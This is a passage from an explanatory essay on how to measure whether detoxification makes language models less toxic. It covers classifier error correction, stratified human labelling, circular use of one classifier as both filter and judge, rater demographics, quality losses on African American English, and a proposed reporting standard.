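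Fiedler found that correcting a grader's verdicts on two models with the same error rates can make the less accurate model look better. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When another language model, Mistral Large, graded the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points below Qwen before any correction. After correction with shared error rates, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the confidence interval was entirely below zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that no longer wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead, but it ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

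To spot such cases, Fiedler recommends checking J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) and how much it differs between the models. In the biology test, J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. These checks would miss the toxicity example, where J only changes from 0.78 to 0.79. The correction fails there because a one-percentage-point change in specificity is twice as large as the prevalence. Fiedler cautions that close comparisons stay fragile even when J looks stable, and asks researchers to publish sensitivity and specificity as well.

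A developer could measure specificity again for every model, but the measurement would have to be precise. If the true specificity is 98%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in either direction moves the estimated prevalence from 0.5% to 0.37% or 0.63%. Measuring specificity that precisely takes about 75,000 labelled harmless texts. The developer could instead show a fall in prevalence from 0.5% to 0.25% directly by having raters label about 9,400 texts per model.

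The correction works better for common types of text. AlDahoul, Tarar and colleagues (2026), in *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere*, used a five-category version to study comments on Facebook posts about other people's misfortunes. About 26% of the comments took pleasure in the misfortune, so a set of 200 hand-labelled comments contained plenty of examples. If 0.5% of a model's outputs were toxic, a random sample of 200 would contain about one toxic text.

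When toxicity is rare, a study needs fewer labels if people label separate random samples of the flagged and passed texts, and the two results are then weighted by how common each kind is. With the classifier in the example, showing a fall in toxicity from 1% to 0.5% would take about 1,500 labeled texts per model, roughly 330 of them flagged, instead of 4,700. The 1,500 figure is approximate because only one to three of the passed texts in each sample would be toxic. Each model's texts are labeled separately, so the method does not assume that the classifier works equally well on both models' texts.

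### One classifier as filter and judge

The third premise is hardest to defend when the same classifier is used both to detoxify the model and to score its output. Welbl and colleagues say they filtered training data with Perspective API because it most closely matched the target of their automatic test, which also used Perspective API for scoring.

Suppose a developer deletes every output of the original model that the classifier flags. The toxicity rate measured by that classifier will then be zero, however inaccurate it is. Actual toxicity has fallen from 0.5% to 0.1%, because the filter removed 400 of the 500 toxic texts. But it also removed 1,990 harmless texts, and the score can't show any further improvement even though 100 toxic texts remain. A second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would still flag about 2.1% of the remaining texts.

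When a classifier flags almost nothing in output it has already filtered, no correction can recover the true rate of toxicity, because the only toxic texts left are the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that flagged nothing in one set of cases, and points out that reweighting cannot recover a rate when there is no signal. It concludes that a near-zero flagged rate is uninformative about the true rate, which is correct for filtered output but too strong in general. If a classifier known to catch 80% of toxic texts flags none in a large sample, that is good evidence that few are toxic.

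Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer loop in which researchers used Perspective API's scores as training labels to build detoxification methods and other classifiers, then graded the results with Perspective API.

Grading with a different classifier does not necessarily make the evaluation independent of the data used to develop the method. Suau and colleagues chose AURA's neurons using comments from a Jigsaw dataset, and the open classifier they used for grading was also trained on Jigsaw data, although they tried to avoid such an overlap. Their human comparison is therefore better evidence for AURA than their automatic scores.

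### Whose standard of toxicity

A claim that a model has become less toxic can be true for most raters but false for the people its outputs insult, because ratings vary with raters' identities and beliefs. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are toxic to most people, and another 1% are toxic only to members of the groups they describe. If detoxification halves the first kind and doesn't change the second, toxicity falls by 50% for most people but by only 25% for members of those groups.

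Detoxification methods could well have this effect, because some of them use training data that leaves out the comments raters disagreed about. Liu and colleagues trained their toxic model on comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and their non-toxic model on comments that no rater had. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, removed comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. Both studies therefore excluded a comment that one rater in five had called toxic.

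Naming the raters tells readers what a claim of reduced toxicity covers, although a developer might object that it doesn't make the model any safer and that no model can satisfy everybody. Another team can check the claim "less toxic to most American crowdworkers", and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finding about people in India.

### What the model lost

A useful claim of further toxicity reduction needs evidence that the score didn't fall because the model got worse, since a model that writes nothing has a toxicity rate of zero. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* calls one form of this problem pseudo-detoxification. A model whose weights were edited to make it safer might answer a request for help with hacking a cash machine by repeating the word "Car". Safety classifiers usually pass such replies. Stronger edits lowered measured toxicity further but also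 produced more repetition. A simple automated check for repeated words and phrases can catch the worst cases.

Smaller losses in text quality are common but not inevitable. Raters found the text generated with AURA less coherent than the original in 32% of pairs and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, the figures were 50% and 7%. But raters found text steered with Liu and colleagues' method as fluent as GPT-2's.

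Losses can also fall mainly on particular groups. Xu and colleagues applied three methods to GPT-2: steering with PPLM, steering with a second language model (GeDi), and further training on non-toxic text (DAPT). They measured each model's perplexity on tweets. A perplexity of 62 means the model is as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

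| Tweets | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic, White-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Non-toxic, White-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Non-toxic, African American English (AAE) | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Non-toxic, mentioning a minority identity | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

Ideally, a detoxification method would raise perplexity only on toxic tweets. Every method raised it by at least as large a factor on harmless tweets that mention minorities as on toxic tweets. PPLM raised it 4.3-fold on the harmless tweets and 2.3-fold on the toxic ones.

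Xu and colleagues also describe the increase for AAE as disproportionate. It is in absolute terms, but the ratios for AAE are only slightly higher than those for harmless White-aligned tweets (2.2 and 2.1 with PPLM). The gap between the dialects grew much more when they made GeDi stronger. Perplexity for AAE rose from about three times that for White-aligned English without detoxification to almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

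Welbl and colleagues found similar patterns when they filtered training data. The model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose more for text about actresses than actors, more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than European Americans, and more for AAE tweets than White-aligned ones. The strictest filter also made the model worse in general. The model's loss matched that of a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

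In the same study, raters noticed hardly any loss of quality. The detoxified versions differed from the original by at most 1% in comprehensibility, 4% in grammaticality, and 1% in consistency with the prompt. The higher loss could still matter in practice, because those raters judged continuations of ordinary web text, and an average over such prompts can hide a problem with one dialect. When Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers compare detoxified models with GPT-2 on 50 prompts in each dialect, the detoxified models did consistently worse on AAE prompts in topic, fluency and style.

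Loss can also fail to reflect damage, especially from output filters. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. If a filter blocked 99% of texts about actresses, the loss on a 100-token document would rise by at most 0.046 per token. By comparison, the strictest training filter added 0.17 per token even on the least toxic documents.

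These losses also matter for the third premise. If a model avoids writing about gay people or Muslims, the classifier wrongly flags less harmless text. The model's flagged rate then falls, but that drop should not count as progress. The measurements date from 2021 and come from small models, so they don't show how large the losses are in current models.

### A workable reporting standard

A developer who wants to claim a further reduction in toxicity could meet all five premises with a study like this:

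1. **Generate and save the texts.** Both models continue the same prompts with the same settings. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the outputs along with their scores and the scoring date.
2. **Score both sets with one fixed classifier.** It should have had no part in the detoxification. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open classifiers with clear version numbers. If a language model does the scoring, they want its settings and instructions published too.
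3. **Have people rate both flagged and passed texts.** The raters should not know which model wrote a text, and each model needs its own random samples of both kinds. About 1,500 texts per model are enough to show a fall from 1% to 0.5% if the classifier is as good as the one in the example.
4. **Describe the raters.** The study should say who they were and what instructions they had, and give separate results for the groups that the texts are most likely to insult.
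5. **Test what else changed.** This includes counting refusals and repetitive replies, checking how often the model still writes about minorities, and comparing the quality of its replies to prompts in different dialects.

Each text needs at least three raters. A single rater who mistakenly flags 2% of harmless texts is no more specific than the classifier in the example. If 0.5% of texts are toxic, that rater's false positives would outnumber the toxic texts by about four to one. If raters make mistakes independently, a majority of three wrongly flags only about 0.1% of harmless texts. However, majority rule hides objections that only a minority of raters share, which is one reason for the separate results in step 4.

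Comparing two models on 1,500 texts each, with three raters per text, takes 9,000 ratings. A large laboratory could collect that many, since the 2022 study of 19 models by Wang, Ping and colleagues collected 28,500. Confirming a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take many times more, and few developers will pay for that many ratings or want to expose raters to the work. Developers can still report that a named version of a classifier flags fewer of a model's outputs than before, without claiming that people would find the model less toxic.
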